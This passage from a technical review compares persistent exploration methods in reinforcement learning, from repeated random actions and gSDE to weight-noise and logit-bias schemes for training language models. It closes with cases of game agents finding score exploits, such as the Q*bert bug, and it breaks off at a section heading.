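With discrete actions, such as game buttons, the simplest way to make noise last is to repeat a random action. Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020) call their version εz-greedy in *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration*. At each step, the agent follows its current policy with probability 1 − ε. Otherwise it picks a random action and repeats it for n steps, where the probability of each n is proportional to 1/n².

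About 61% of these random choices last a single step, 6% last at least ten steps and 0.6% last at least a hundred. Suppose an agent that can move left or right explores all the time and needs to move right ten times in a row. If it chooses each move independently, it succeeds once in 1,024 attempts on average. With repeated actions, there is a 3% chance that its very first choice is to move right and lasts at least ten steps. But if the task requires ten moves that alternate between right and left, the agent is about 90 times less likely to succeed with repeated actions than with independent choices.

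The method did clearly better than ordinary ε-greedy on four small tasks with sparse rewards, including Mountain Car and a 23 × 23 grid with one reward on the far side. The researchers then tested it on 57 Atari games with R2D2, a relative of DQN that has a memory, training for 30 billion frames. In the table, a median of 1 is human level, and the human gap measures how far the agent falls short of human scores on average.

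| Exploration in R2D2 | Median score | Human gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.44 | 0.102 |
| Repeated random actions | 17.77 | 0.077 |
| Bootstrapped value estimates | 16.62 | 0.096 |
| RND novelty bonus | 11.14 | 0.151 |

After 200 million frames, repetition reduced Rainbow's human gap from 0.143 with ordinary ε-greedy choice to 0.130, and barely changed the median (2.30 against 2.26). The standard version of Rainbow, which explores with noisy layers, had a gap of 0.139 and a median of 2.03, lower than both of the others.

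The comparison does not hold the amount of randomness fixed. If ε is 0.01 and repeated actions last five steps on average, the agent spends almost 5% of its steps on random actions instead of 1%. But more randomness alone would not reproduce the benefit in open spaces. On an open grid, Dabney and colleagues found that even an agent making independent random moves all the time needed many steps to reach the far corners.

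They also varied the distribution of durations, first in a simple chain and then with R2D2 on six Atari games. Both very short and very long repetitions did worse than a mixture with occasional long ones. Pink noise may work well for a similar reason, since it also mixes many durations.

An agent that is repeating an action ignores what it observes, which limits where repetition works. Dabney and colleagues expect ordinary ε-greedy to do better when the effect of each button changes from state to state, a maze turns every few steps, or obstacles end the episode. *State-Novelty Guided Action Persistence in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that repetition with a fixed distribution of durations was ineffective on complex tasks, especially those in which a robot touches objects. Its method, which bases the duration on how unfamiliar the current state is, achieved higher returns.

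### Redrawing every n steps

In generalised state-dependent exploration (gSDE), the method in which Raffin and colleagues redraw a random function of the state every n steps, the agent computes

a = μ(s) + Θ̂ z(s)

where z(s) is the output of the policy network's last hidden layer, and Θ̂ is the random matrix that the agent redraws. The policy also computes μ(s) from z(s), so the offset is equivalent to noise in the network's final weights, as it is for a linear policy. Varying n therefore tests persistence for weight noise in one layer.

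Raffin and colleagues compared this method with other kinds of noise on four simulated robots, using SAC and ten runs of a million steps for each setting. The table shows the average return.

| Noise | HalfCheetah | Ant | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,562 | 2,600 | 1,661 | 2,216 |
| Independent action noise | 2,994 | 3,394 | 2,434 | 2,225 |
| Ornstein–Uhlenbeck | 2,692 | 2,849 | 2,200 | 2,089 |
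| Weight noise | 2,834 | 3,294 | 1,685 | 2,294 |
| gSDE, n = 8 | 2,850 | 3,459 | 2,646 | 2,341 |
| gSDE, n = 64 | 2,970 | 3,160 | 2,476 | 2,324 |
| gSDE, whole episode | 2,741 | 3,044 | 2,503 | 2,267 |

On all four robots, gSDE had a lower average return when it kept one noise draw for the whole episode than when it redrew the noise every eight steps. Only the gap on Ant, about 3.5 standard errors, is large compared with the random error. These tasks give frequent rewards, and SAC partly solved them without any added noise, so the results are weak evidence about tasks with distant rewards.

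PPO was more sensitive to n. On Walker2D, agents that kept the same noise for too long explored too little within an episode, while redrawing it at almost every step brought back the problems of independent noise.

On a real robot, persistent noise can be necessary for mechanical reasons unrelated to finding rewards. Motors smooth out rapid changes, so independent perturbations partly cancel, and the shaking causes wear. When Raffin and colleagues tried independent noise on a robot neck driven by four tendons, they had to stop early because it was damaging the tendons. With gSDE, the robot learned in two hours to follow target poses with average errors below 3 degrees and 3 millimetres.

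### Following one value estimate for an episode

Bootstrapped DQN, which Osband and colleagues introduced in 2016, stores its sets of value estimates in separate output layers of one network, called heads. The agent picks one head k at random for each episode and always takes the action with the highest estimate according to that head:

a = argmaxₐ Qₖ(s, a)

Plappert and colleagues tested a version in which each head learned from a random half of the agent's experience. The heads therefore give similar estimates where the agent has plenty of data and can differ where it has little. If one head overestimates the value of an unfamiliar part of the game, an agent that follows that head for an episode will keep moving towards that part.

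This worked less well than weight noise on the chain task, and the R2D2 table shows that it helped less than repeating random actions on Atari. Lasting deviations that depend on the state are not always better than lasting deviations that ignore it. In many Atari games, it is useful to try moving in one direction for a while, whatever is on the screen.

### Why pink noise can succeed where drifting noise failed

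The next table sets out the methods by the properties that the experiments varied.

| Method | Where the noise enters | How long one draw lasts | Depends on the state? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoisyNet with DQN | Weights | One action | Yes | Large gains on Atari |
| NoisyNet with A3C | Weights, plus sampled actions | A short run of steps | Yes | Smaller gains on Atari |
| Weight noise (Plappert and colleagues) | Weights | An episode | Yes | Learned two sparse robot tasks that action noise did not |
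| Bootstrapped DQN | Choice of value estimate | An episode | Yes | Small gains with R2D2 |
| gSDE | Actions, equivalent to the last layer's weights | n steps | Yes | n = 8 at least as good as a whole episode |
| Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise | Actions | Fades at a rate set by κ | No | Worse than pink noise |
| Pink and other coloured noise | Actions | A mixture of durations | No | Pink best off-policy, β = 0.5 best for PPO |
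| Repeated random actions | Actions | A random number of steps | No | Better than ε-greedy on sparse tasks |

Persistence helps in several of these methods without any noise in the weights, so ordinary policy gradients can get part of the benefit that researchers attribute to weight noise. But Plappert and colleagues found that weight noise performed far better than Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise on HalfCheetah, which seems to show that persistent action noise is a poor substitute.

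The two findings are compatible, because Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise is close to red noise and Eberhard and colleagues also found it worse than pink noise. It may have failed on HalfCheetah because it had too much of the wrong kind of persistence. The strength of the noise may also have mattered. Plappert and colleagues set σ to 0.2 for both kinds of action noise, so if σ plays the role of s in the update rule, the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise was the stronger of the two.

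However, pink noise might not have done much better on that robot. Cheetah Run, a similar task in the PPO study, was one of the six where white noise did best, and pink noise was significantly worse. A running robot has to push its legs back and forth several times a second. A slowly drifting offset pushes a joint in the same direction throughout the stride, but a change in the weights can push it forwards in one position and backwards in another, and so produce a different gait. If this explanation is right, weight noise helped because its deviations both persisted and depended on the state.

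Raffin and colleagues' results do not support this. On their HalfCheetah, gSDE with one draw per episode has both properties, but it scored about the same as Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise (2,741 against 2,692). Weight noise scored 2,834, and independent action noise had the highest average. They used a different simulator and SAC instead of DDPG, so their agents may never have settled into the wriggling that Plappert and colleagues' robots got stuck in. To find out what stopped the wriggling, researchers would need to run DDPG on the original task and redraw the weight noise at different intervals while keeping its strength constant.

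## Weight noise in the training of language models

A language model normally explores by drawing each token at random from its own probabilities. The random draws are independent, like the jitter that action noise adds to a robot's motors, but their effects often don't cancel out as the jitter does, because each token affects the probabilities of the tokens after it.

### How one sampled token can steer a response

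Suppose a model has to prove a statement about whole numbers. It begins with "by induction" in 10% of its responses and tries a direct calculation in the rest. After it samples "by induction", those words are part of the input for every later token, and the model goes on to write a base case and an inductive step. If each of the next 50 tokens of a correct proof has a probability of 0.99, the model completes the proof in about 6% of its responses. If it had to choose induction again at each of those 50 tokens, with a probability of 0.1 each time, the probability of completing the proof would be 10⁻⁵¹.

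The draws in this example are as independent as those in a robot's motors, but the steps are related because the first draw changed the state and the change lasted. When noise pushes a robot slightly off its path, a good controller usually steers it back, so the effect of one push fades. But a token stays in the input until the response ends, and models learn from text whose writers mostly carry out the plans they announce. Mistakes also stay in the input, so a wrong digit in the third line can spoil every line after it.

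Sampling tokens can produce consistent behaviour without any weight noise, provided the model writes out a plan and follows it. Weight noise could still help if the current policy almost never produces the right plan, because a perturbation might make that plan more likely. It could also help with tendencies that never appear as a plan, such as checking intermediate results more often. With token sampling, each check depends on a separate draw, whereas one change in the weights could make all of them more likely.

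### Temperature and the ranking of tokens

The usual way to make a language model explore more is to raise its temperature. At each step the model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. The probability of token v is proportional to

exp(ℓᵥ / T)

where ℓᵥ is the logit and T is the temperature. A higher T brings the probabilities closer together but never changes their order. Noise in the weights changes the logits themselves, so it can change the order too.

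The table gives an example with three tokens. In the last column, a perturbation has changed the logits to 4, 4.5 and 0.

| Token | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 1.5 | Perturbed weights, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual next step | 5 | 0.876 | 0.770 | 0.375 |
| Unusual but valid step | 3 | 0.118 | 0.203 | 0.618 |
| Nonsense | 0 | 0.006 | 0.027 | 0.007 |

Raising the temperature less than doubles the probability of the unusual step but makes the nonsense token almost five times as likely. If the model faces the same choice 100 times, its chance of never producing the nonsense token falls from 55% to 6%. The perturbation in the table makes the unusual step the most likely choice and barely changes the probability of the nonsense token. That result was lucky, and another random perturbation might raise the probability of the nonsense token instead.

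*Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* treats the fixed ranking as a basic limit on exploration through temperature. A model that samples can still draw its second choice at any step, so the limit makes some responses unlikely rather than impossible. A solution that needs the unusual step at 20 separate places has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ at T = 1 and 10⁻¹⁴ at T = 1.5, but about one in 15,000 with the perturbed weights. The last figure assumes that the 20 places are similar enough for one perturbation to shift them all the same way.

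### GRPO with one perturbation per training step

Researchers have tested weight noise mainly in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a language model on tasks whose answers a program can check. A common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that compares several responses to the same question. Each response's advantage is the z-score of its reward within the group, the same kind of score that Qiu and colleagues use in ES. GRPO then raises the probability of the tokens in responses with a positive advantage. If one response out of eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65 and the others' is −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. When a model solves a question only once in 1,000 attempts, more than 99% of groups of eight contain no correct response.

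Researchers test whether training makes new solutions reachable by measuring pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. *Learning to Explore with Parameter-Space Noise* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses showing that RLVR mainly raises pass@1 and raises pass@256 much less. This suggests that RLVR makes the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, but doesn't add many new ones.

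Bai and colleagues tried to improve this by adding weight noise to GRPO. A training step of their method, PSN-GRPO, has three parts:

1. Add Gaussian noise of size σ to the weights and use the perturbed model to write eight responses to each of 512 questions.
2. Check the answers and calculate the advantages within each group of eight.
3. Update the unperturbed weights, correcting for the fact that a different model wrote the responses.

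By default, the noise goes only into the MLP layers, the parts of the network that process each token position separately. When k was at least 128, this gave a higher pass@k on one model than adding noise to all layers or to the output layer alone.

The perturbed model still samples its tokens at random, so PSN-GRPO combines both kinds of noise. All 4,096 responses in a step come from the same perturbed model. The perturbation can make a rare solution more likely in each of the eight responses to a question, but those responses differ from one another only because of token sampling.

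The correction in the third part is called truncated importance sampling. It multiplies each token's contribution to the update by

w = min(π(a | s; θ) / π(a | s; θ + ε), 10)

where a is the token, s is the question with the response so far, and ε is the noise. A token that the perturbed model favours twice as much as the unperturbed model counts for half. The cap of 10 stops a few tokens from dominating the update. With the correction, average pass@256 rose from 74.3% to 76.9%.

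The correction also limits how much the model can learn from a successful response that it was unlikely to write without the noise. If the perturbed model writes a token with probability 0.5 and the unperturbed model would write it with probability 0.01, w is 0.02, so the update barely reinforces that token. ES can also train language models on its own, and it has no such factor, so it can learn from a success however unlikely the response was beforehand.

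At a noise size of σ = 0.006, PSN-GRPO reached its highest average pass@256 but lost accuracy at pass@1, so Bai and colleagues recommend 0.004 or 0.005. They also tried two ways of adjusting σ during training. One, from Plappert and colleagues, keeps the noise's effect on the policy close to a target, but it adjusts σ a step late, so easy questions may get the noise that suited hard ones.

The other scheduler has the unperturbed model write two trial responses to each question before the main ones. If the two are more alike and the model is more confident than usual, σ rises by 1%. Otherwise it falls by 1%. Full perturbed groups would measure the effect of the noise more directly, but writing them twice would nearly double the training time. The trial responses slow training by about 8%.

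The table shows average scores over five mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with 7 billion weights.

| Training method | pass@2 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 42.7% | 74.7% |
| PSN-GRPO, fixed σ | 43.6% | 77.1% |
| PSN-GRPO, σ adjusted a step late | 42.5% | 75.1% |
| PSN-GRPO, σ adjusted from trial responses | 44.1% | 79.5% |

Using trial responses to adjust the noise raised pass@256 by 2.4 points over fixed noise, which is a large gain for a scheduler that can't move σ more than 20% from its starting value. Bai and colleagues report a single score for each setting, so we can't tell how much the results would vary if they repeated the training.

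Weight noise can also be a by-product of quantisation, which stores numbers such as weights with fewer bits. QeRL, a method that Huang and colleagues published in 2025, uses quantisation to make RLVR more efficient. Bai and colleagues say the resulting rounding errors unexpectedly improved exploration. They add that the QeRL study did not systematically examine where the noise should go or how large it should be.

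### Do longer responses benefit more?

If weight noise helps because its deviations are consistent, its advantage should grow with the number of steps. Bai and colleagues report this pattern in a comparison of PSN-GRPO at a fixed σ of 0.004 with ordinary GRPO at the best of several training temperatures. Temperatures above 1.5 made GRPO worse, which they attribute to small, unrelated errors accumulating over a long chain of reasoning.

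| Benchmark | Average response length in tokens | pass@256, best temperature | pass@256, PSN-GRPO | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 23 | 738 | 99.9% | 100.0% | 0.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 923 | 77.9% | 80.1% | 2.2 |
| AIME 25 | 1,030 | 61.6% | 62.2% | 0.6 |
| AIME 24 | 1,978 | 72.7% | 81.6% | 8.9 |

The gain does not rise steadily with response length, since AIME 25 has longer responses than OlympiadBench but a smaller gain. AMC 23 left almost no room for improvement. The claim therefore depends heavily on AIME 24, a set of 30 problems from a US school mathematics competition.

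AIME 24 has 30 problems, so a few lucky responses can produce a large gain. Bai and colleagues estimate pass@256 from 300 responses per problem, so a problem with a single correct response scores 85%. One correct response on each of three previously unsolved problems would raise the average by 8.5 points.

They also report two different AIME 24 scores for PSN-GRPO with the same σ, 81.6% in the comparison with temperatures and 74.6% in the comparison of noise schedules. If we use the scores from the noise-schedule comparison, the gain over the best temperature is 1.9 points on AIME 24 and 3.8 on AIME 25, so the gain is no longer largest on the benchmark with the longest responses.

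Some of the new successes may not involve new reasoning either. Bai and colleagues looked at AIME 24 problems that the original model failed in all 300 attempts and the PSN-trained model solved at least once. They conclude that the successful responses mostly used approaches absent from the original model's attempts. But a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average still has a 55% chance of failing 300 times in a row, so the original model may already have been capable of using these approaches on rare occasions.

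The example they present also contains an error. Each corner of a regular octagon is coloured red or blue at random, and the task is to find the probability that some rotation moves every blue corner to a position that was originally red. According to their summary of the PSN-trained model's solution, two adjacent blue corners can never satisfy this condition, but rotating the octagon by two positions moves both to positions that were originally red.

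The summary gives 20, 40 and 46 suitable colourings with two, three and four blue corners respectively. The correct counts are 28, 56 and 22. Both sets add up to 106, so the final answer is still right. If the summary accurately reflects the reasoning, a program that checks only the final answer would give full reward to faulty reasoning.

In a test on a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, average pass@1 fell from 33.8% to 31.9% with weight noise of σ = 0.001, while average pass@256 rose from 72.0% to 72.5%. The noise would therefore hurt a user who wants one answer and, on average, only slightly help one who can check 256. Pass@256 rose by 2.7 points on AIME 24 and 3.7 on AIME 25. The detailed results leave out AMC 23, but the averages imply that pass@256 fell by about five points there.

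### Giving the same question to several perturbed models

PSN-GRPO uses one perturbation for every response in a training step, so an unlucky draw affects the whole step. The 3PO methods in *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* test different ways of dividing perturbations among responses. All of them produce 16 responses per question:

- **B3PO** draws one perturbation per step, as PSN-GRPO does.
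- **M3PO** draws four and produces four responses with each. It compares a response only with the others from the same perturbed model.
- **C3PO** also draws four and produces four responses with each, but compares all 16 together.

The difference between M3PO and C3PO matters most when a perturbation determines whether the model succeeds. Suppose three of four perturbed models get a question wrong in all four attempts, and the fourth gets it right in all four. In M3PO, all four responses in each group have the same reward, so every advantage is zero. In C3PO, the four correct responses get an advantage of 1.73 and the rest get −0.58, so the model can learn from the successful perturbation.

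The 3PO methods also learn how much noise to add to each weight. They use an optimiser called IVON, which sets the noise for a weight to approximately

σ = 1 / √(λh)

Here h estimates how sharply the training loss curves as that weight changes, so more sensitive weights receive less noise. The designer controls the overall amount of noise through λ. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the chosen settings start every weight at a σ of about 0.0003, roughly a thirteenth of the 0.004 that PSN-GRPO uses on the same model. The setups aren't quite the same, because the 3PO experiments start from a version of the model already trained on worked solutions and also add noise outside the MLP layers.

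The table shows average pass@1 over six mathematics benchmarks. Polaris is a version of GRPO that raises the temperature when the model's choices become too narrow.

| Method | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 42.99% | 45.37% |
| Polaris | 41.47% | 45.78% |
| B3PO | 42.73% | 46.19% |
| M3PO | 43.22% | 46.39% |
| C3PO | 44.04% | 46.88% |

C3PO did best on both models, but it led GRPO on Olmo by only about one point, and each average has a standard error of about half a point. Across three random seeds per method on Olmo, C3PO scored higher than GRPO every time, by 0.89 points on average. It also did better on a programming benchmark, at 15.17% against 13.77%.

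Part of the gain could come from the optimiser rather than from exploration, because the GRPO runs used a different optimiser, AdamW. With a single perturbation per step, B3PO produced more than half of C3PO's gain on Qwen but scored slightly below GRPO on Olmo, so the improvement on Olmo required several perturbations.

To measure exploration more directly, the researchers compared each method with GRPO on the same training questions. They counted a question as "rescued" if the method produced at least one correct response and GRPO produced none, and as "lost" in the opposite case. M3PO and C3PO rescued more questions than they lost throughout training. B3PO's advantage faded, and Polaris lost more than it rescued. Polaris also produced more responses with no readable answer, which is expected if a higher temperature makes nonsense tokens more likely.

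This measure separates the effect of exploration from the effect of learning only near the start of training. Later, C3PO's model may have learned more than GRPO's, and that alone could let it solve a question that GRPO misses. Early rescues are therefore better evidence that the perturbations themselves helped.

The researchers also replaced C3PO's learned noise with fixed noise of matched size, using the same σ for every weight. Olmo's average fell to 42.12%, below both C3PO and ordinary GRPO. Dividing the responses among four perturbed models was therefore not enough by itself, and how the noise was spread across the weights seems to matter.

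The reason is less clear. Starting the reinforcement learning with noise sizes that IVON had learned in the earlier training phase gave no clear benefit. After that phase, more than 92% of the values of h were within 10% of their starting point, so the noise was nearly the same for every weight. Any useful differences in noise between weights must have developed during the reinforcement learning. PSN-GRPO, which used equal noise in the weights it perturbed, improved on GRPO, but its main gains were in pass@256, whereas the 3PO experiments measured pass@1.

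C3PO also needs a correction because four different models write the responses. It discards a response if the policy being trained is less than half as likely, or more than twice as likely, to produce it as the model that wrote it. Without this rule, rewards barely rose during training. But the rule also discards discoveries that depend on a large change in behaviour.

The researchers also tried using weight noise alone, giving each response its own perturbed model and always choosing the most probable token. Rewards varied widely, and even the most stable run did much worse than C3PO with token sampling. Qiu and colleagues used ES to train language models with this kind of exploration, but the ES update doesn't depend on how likely each token was. The successful 3PO methods used both weight noise and token sampling.

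### Searching near a pretrained model

Weight noise can improve a language model's scores even without updates to the weights. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) tested RandOpt, which creates up to 5,000 randomly perturbed copies of a model and scores each on a small set of training questions. The best copies, usually 50, then answer new questions by majority vote.

RandOpt mostly matched or outperformed PPO, GRPO and ES for the same amount of training computation. But its answers took 50 times as much computation to produce, and the PPO and GRPO models in the main comparison generated only one response per question. Voting over 50 responses improved those models' results too.

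Gan and Isola attribute the result to a "thicket" of useful models around the pretrained one. In a family of models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, they found that adding noise with σ = 0.005 improved the score on a task more often in larger models. Most of the improved copies were specialists, better on some tasks and worse on others.

The search depends on what the model has already learned. RandOpt achieved almost nothing with untrained networks and failed on a small early model, GPT-2. Gan and Isola reproduced this dependence in a small network that predicts the next point of a curve. Before the network was trained, small perturbations hardly changed its predictions. When it had been trained on straight lines, waves and other shapes, perturbed copies continued a given line in many different ways, and some fitted it well. When it had been trained only on straight lines, its predictions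 were already almost perfect, so the noise had nothing to improve. The ladder-climbing example also relied on earlier training.

Some of the improvements come from better formatting rather than better reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, RandOpt raised the accuracy of a model with 3 billion weights to 86.7%. For 19.0% of the questions, the original model already had the right number but wrote it in a format that the checker rejected. For another 12.3%, the original model's answer was wrong and RandOpt's was right. Always writing the answer in the required place is the kind of steady tendency that one lasting perturbation can easily produce.

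### The same gains from a fixed bias on the output

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains and then asked whether they require noise in the weights. Perturbing a single block of layers already recovered much of the improvement. They then left all the weights alone and added a random bias to the logits:

ℓ′ = ℓ + σε

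The list ε contains one random number for each token in the vocabulary, so each copy of the model favours and avoids different words. A copy always chooses the token with the highest biased logit. As in RandOpt, the researchers selected the 50 best copies and had them vote.

The bias stays fixed for the whole response and for every question the copy answers. In the terms of the earlier comparisons, this is action noise that persists for a very long time. The experiment therefore tests whether the noise has to be in the weights, but not whether it has to persist.

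On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the bias raised Olmo's accuracy from 63.3% to 81.3%. Weight noise reached 74.7% with the same number of copies and 80.7% with five times as many. Dufour and colleagues also ran a closely matched comparison with Gan and Isola's code, covering four models and seven tasks. The two kinds of noise were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of the 28 combinations of model and task. The bias did better in three, all on reasoning tasks, and weight noise did better in three that involved stories or chemistry.

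A constant bias can be this useful because the model's logits still depend on the context. A small bias toward "therefore" has no effect where the model strongly favours another word, but it can change the direction of an argument where "therefore" is nearly tied with other words.

The matched comparison also included majority voting over 50 responses sampled at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature sampling is equivalent to adding fresh noise from a Gumbel distribution to the logits at every step and choosing the token with the highest total. The three methods therefore differ in where they add noise and how long it lasts. The table shows their accuracy on Countdown, a task where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target.

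| Model | Unperturbed | Lasting weight noise | Lasting logit bias | Fresh noise at each token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.5% | 33.2% | 40.4% | 24.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 13.7% | 53.5% | 57.1% | 56.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 66.6% | 91.8% | 91.6% | 92.0% |

For Olmo, fresh noise did as well as lasting noise, so different attempts and a vote were enough to produce its large gain on this task, without weight noise or persistence. The smallest model in the table did benefit from lasting noise, and Dufour and colleagues attribute this benefit to selection. A copy that does well on the practice questions may also do well on new ones because it keeps the same perturbation. If the noise changes with every response, no copy lasts long enough to be selected.

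The copy that scores best during selection may do so partly by luck. On Countdown, the best single copy of Olmo with weight noise, without the vote, improved by 11 points on the questions used to select it but by only 2.4 on new ones.

A lasting bias can also make a correct response less likely, as Dufour and colleagues show with two tokens, A and B. Suppose the model slightly prefers A at the first step and B at the second. With fresh noise at each step, it chooses the preferred token with probability 0.6, so it writes the correct sequence, AB, 36% of the time. With a lasting bias, a copy that strongly favours A writes AA and one that strongly favours B writes BB, so AB appears only 20% of the time. If the correct sequence is instead AA and the model prefers A at both steps, the lasting bias raises the probability of AA from 36% to 60%. The lever that the agent had to push and then pull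 showed the same trade-off.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) provide related evidence from ordinary training in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*. They split the changes that a standard fine-tuning method makes inside a model into a part that is the same for every input and a part that varies. Keeping only the constant part preserved 85% of the improvement on 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training just one constant vector per layer gave an average accuracy of 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for the standard method and 62.0% for the model before fine-tuning. Much of the skill was apparently already present, and a constant change was enough to bring it out. But training had to find the right direction for that change, which a random perturbation can find only by chance.

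The logit-bias results may not carry over to PSN-GRPO. Dufour and colleagues argue that small weight perturbations act mainly through a simple, nearly linear shift in the logits. To test this, they added noise to all of Olmo's weights and checked how often the linear approximation predicted the new top token when the noise changed it. The approximation was right 90% of the time at σ = 0.001, but only 47% at 0.004 and 25% at 0.006. PSN-GRPO uses noise of 0.004 to 0.006 on a different model and only in some layers, so the percentages won't be the same. Still, noise of that size may change the model's behaviour in ways that a small shift in the logits can't reproduce. Comparing PSN-GRPO with GRPO trained using a fixed random logit bias for each response would show whether perturbing the weights matters for exploration during training.

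## Exploits found in games and simulations

Scores rarely show whether an agent found an exploit, so the evidence on whether weight-noise methods find long exploits that policy gradients miss comes mostly from individual cases that researchers noticed while watching their agents play.

### A million points in Q*bert

In the Atari game Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms, changes the colour of each one and avoids enemies. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained a network with 1.7 million weights to play it, using the older ES variant that averages the best 50 of 798 perturbations. Each perturbed copy played one game of up to 25,000 steps and always chose the action with the highest output. The game continued after a lost life so the agent could learn strategies that span several lives. They repeated the training three times, each for ten hours on 400 processors.

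The agents found two exploits. In one, the agent collects some points and then stops trying to finish the level. It waits until an enemy is next to it, then jumps off the pyramid. The enemy follows and dies too. The agent loses a life, but killing the enemy earns enough points for a new one, so the agent can keep repeating the trick.

This is a short exploit repeated many times. An agent that jumps off by accident while an enemy is beside it gets the points almost immediately, without first completing a long unrewarded sequence of actions. The exploit depends on how the researchers set up the training. If a game had ended at the first lost life, the agent could have used the exploit only once per game. If the researchers had clipped every reward to at most 1, killing the enemy would have earned no more than changing the colour of one platform.

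The other exploit is the bug worth almost a million points. After completing the first level, the agent jumps from platform to platform in what looks like a random order. The game then stays on that level, the platforms start to blink, and the score climbs until time runs out. Chrabaszcz and colleagues don't know why. According to Silicon UK's *‘Evolutionary’ AI Tricks Classic Video Game Q\*bert Into Delivering Points Overdrive*, Warren Davis, who worked on the original arcade game, agreed that this didn't look right but doubted that the arcade version would do the same.

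Ordinary rewards explain how the agent learned to complete the level. The jumps after that are harder to explain, and Chrabaszcz and colleagues don't report how many it takes to trigger the bug.

### How exact the jumps had to be

The policy that found the bug triggered it in 8 of 30 test games. With so few games, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 46%.

Other policies that Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained on this game scored exactly the same in all 30 tests, so the random idle moves at the start of each test don't always disturb play. The bug seems to be more sensitive to timing, perhaps because it matters where the enemies are when the level ends.

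We can't tell from a 27% success rate how exact each jump had to be. We would see the same rate if the bug required ten jumps and each went right 88% of the time, or 100 jumps and each went right 98.7% of the time. We would also see it if almost any jumps worked, but only when an enemy was in the right place, and that happened in about one game in four. To distinguish between these explanations, a researcher could save the game at the end of the first level, play many random series of jumps from there, and count how many trigger the bug.

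The training method may also have contributed to the low success rate. Each copy played only one game per update, so a copy that could trigger the bug from just a few starting points still scored highest if it started from one of them. ES favours behaviour that survives changes to the weights, but that behaviour may still fail from a different starting point.

### Whether weight noise found the bug

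Chrabaszcz and colleagues also trained their own implementation of the ES used by Salimans and colleagues, with the same network and training time. The table shows average game scores, with the three runs sorted from best to worst at each stage.

| Algorithm | Early in training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Older ES variant | 8,000; 6,625; 5,850 | 263,242; 16,673; 5,137 |
| ES of Salimans and colleagues | 8,275; 1,400; 1,250 | 12,775; 5,075; 4,300 |

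All six runs used weight noise, and only one ended with a policy that reached the bug. One success in three runs against none in three is no evidence of a difference between the two algorithms, though the older variant gives its best copy more influence over the update, which could help it keep a rare discovery. One success in six runs is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between 0.4% and 64%.

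The researchers didn't train an agent with action noise, so their experiment provides no evidence that weight noise caused the discovery. The nearest comparison is with the policy-gradient scores that Salimans and colleagues list for the same game. A3C averaged 13,752 points and A2C, a closely related method, averaged 15,759. If these agents had triggered the bug in even 2% of their games, their averages would have exceeded 19,000, so they must have triggered it rarely or never.

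But A3C had trained on only 320 million frames. The older ES variant hadn't found the bug by its early checkpoint either, which the researchers saved after two hours or a billion frames, whichever came first. So we can't tell whether A3C would have found it with as much experience as ES had by the end of training.

There seems to be no published account of a value-learning or policy-gradient agent reaching this bug later, so we don't know how much experience one would need. Someone would have to watch the games to confirm that an agent had found the bug, because an agent can also get a high score by completing level after level.

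ES could also have found the bug without any advantage from lasting noise. Chrabaszcz and colleagues say that their training could run for thousands of updates, and a thousand updates use about 800,000 games. The player can jump in four directions. If every copy finished the first level and then made eight random jumps, any particular series of eight would occur in about 12 of those games. Lasting noise is a likely explanation only if the bug requires a much longer series or very precise timing.

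### Strange gaits and dead ends

Salimans and colleagues found that ES learned a wide variety of gaits on the simulated humanoid, including walking sideways and backwards. They never saw such gaits with TRPO and took this as a sign that ES explores in a qualitatively different way.

Walking backwards resembles an exploit if the designer wanted a normal walk and the reward depends only on movement, though it isn't a bug. It takes many coordinated steps, but the humanoid can learn it gradually if every small movement in the right direction earns reward. A perturbation that makes the body lean backwards a little may earn slightly more reward, and later updates can turn the lean into a gait. The unusual gaits therefore suggest that ES runs start off in more varied directions, but not that ES can find a long sequence of actions before any of them earns reward.

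Salimans and colleagues don't say how many ES runs produced unusual gaits or how many TRPO runs they watched. If a gait appears in 10% of TRPO runs, a researcher who watches six has a 53% chance of missing it, and one who watches 28 has a 5% chance. Salimans and colleagues trained the humanoid with ES seven times for each of several processor counts, so they had many opportunities to see a rare gait under ES.

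In other games, ES settled on poor strategies. In Seaquest, the player controls a submarine that has to surface for oxygen. Chrabaszcz and colleagues found that in most ES runs the agent learned to dive to the bottom and shoot left and right until the oxygen ran out. In the racing game Enduro, the car accelerated down the middle of the road and bounced off the cars in front. Both strategies score much better than random play, which Chrabaszcz and colleagues believe makes them hard for ES to leave.

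Seaquest fits poorly with the idea that weight noise is good at finding long sequences of actions. To surface, the agent has to keep moving up for many steps, and weight noise should produce this kind of steady deviation. But a copy that surfaces too early loses time for shooting and may score less than the other copies, in which case ES moves the weights away from it.

Scores on Enduro depended heavily on the learning rule. The older ES variant ended below 90 points, while DQN with weight noise scored 1,672.5 in the earlier comparison. A2C scored 0, so low scores aren't specific to ES.

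### Box surfing in hide-and-seek

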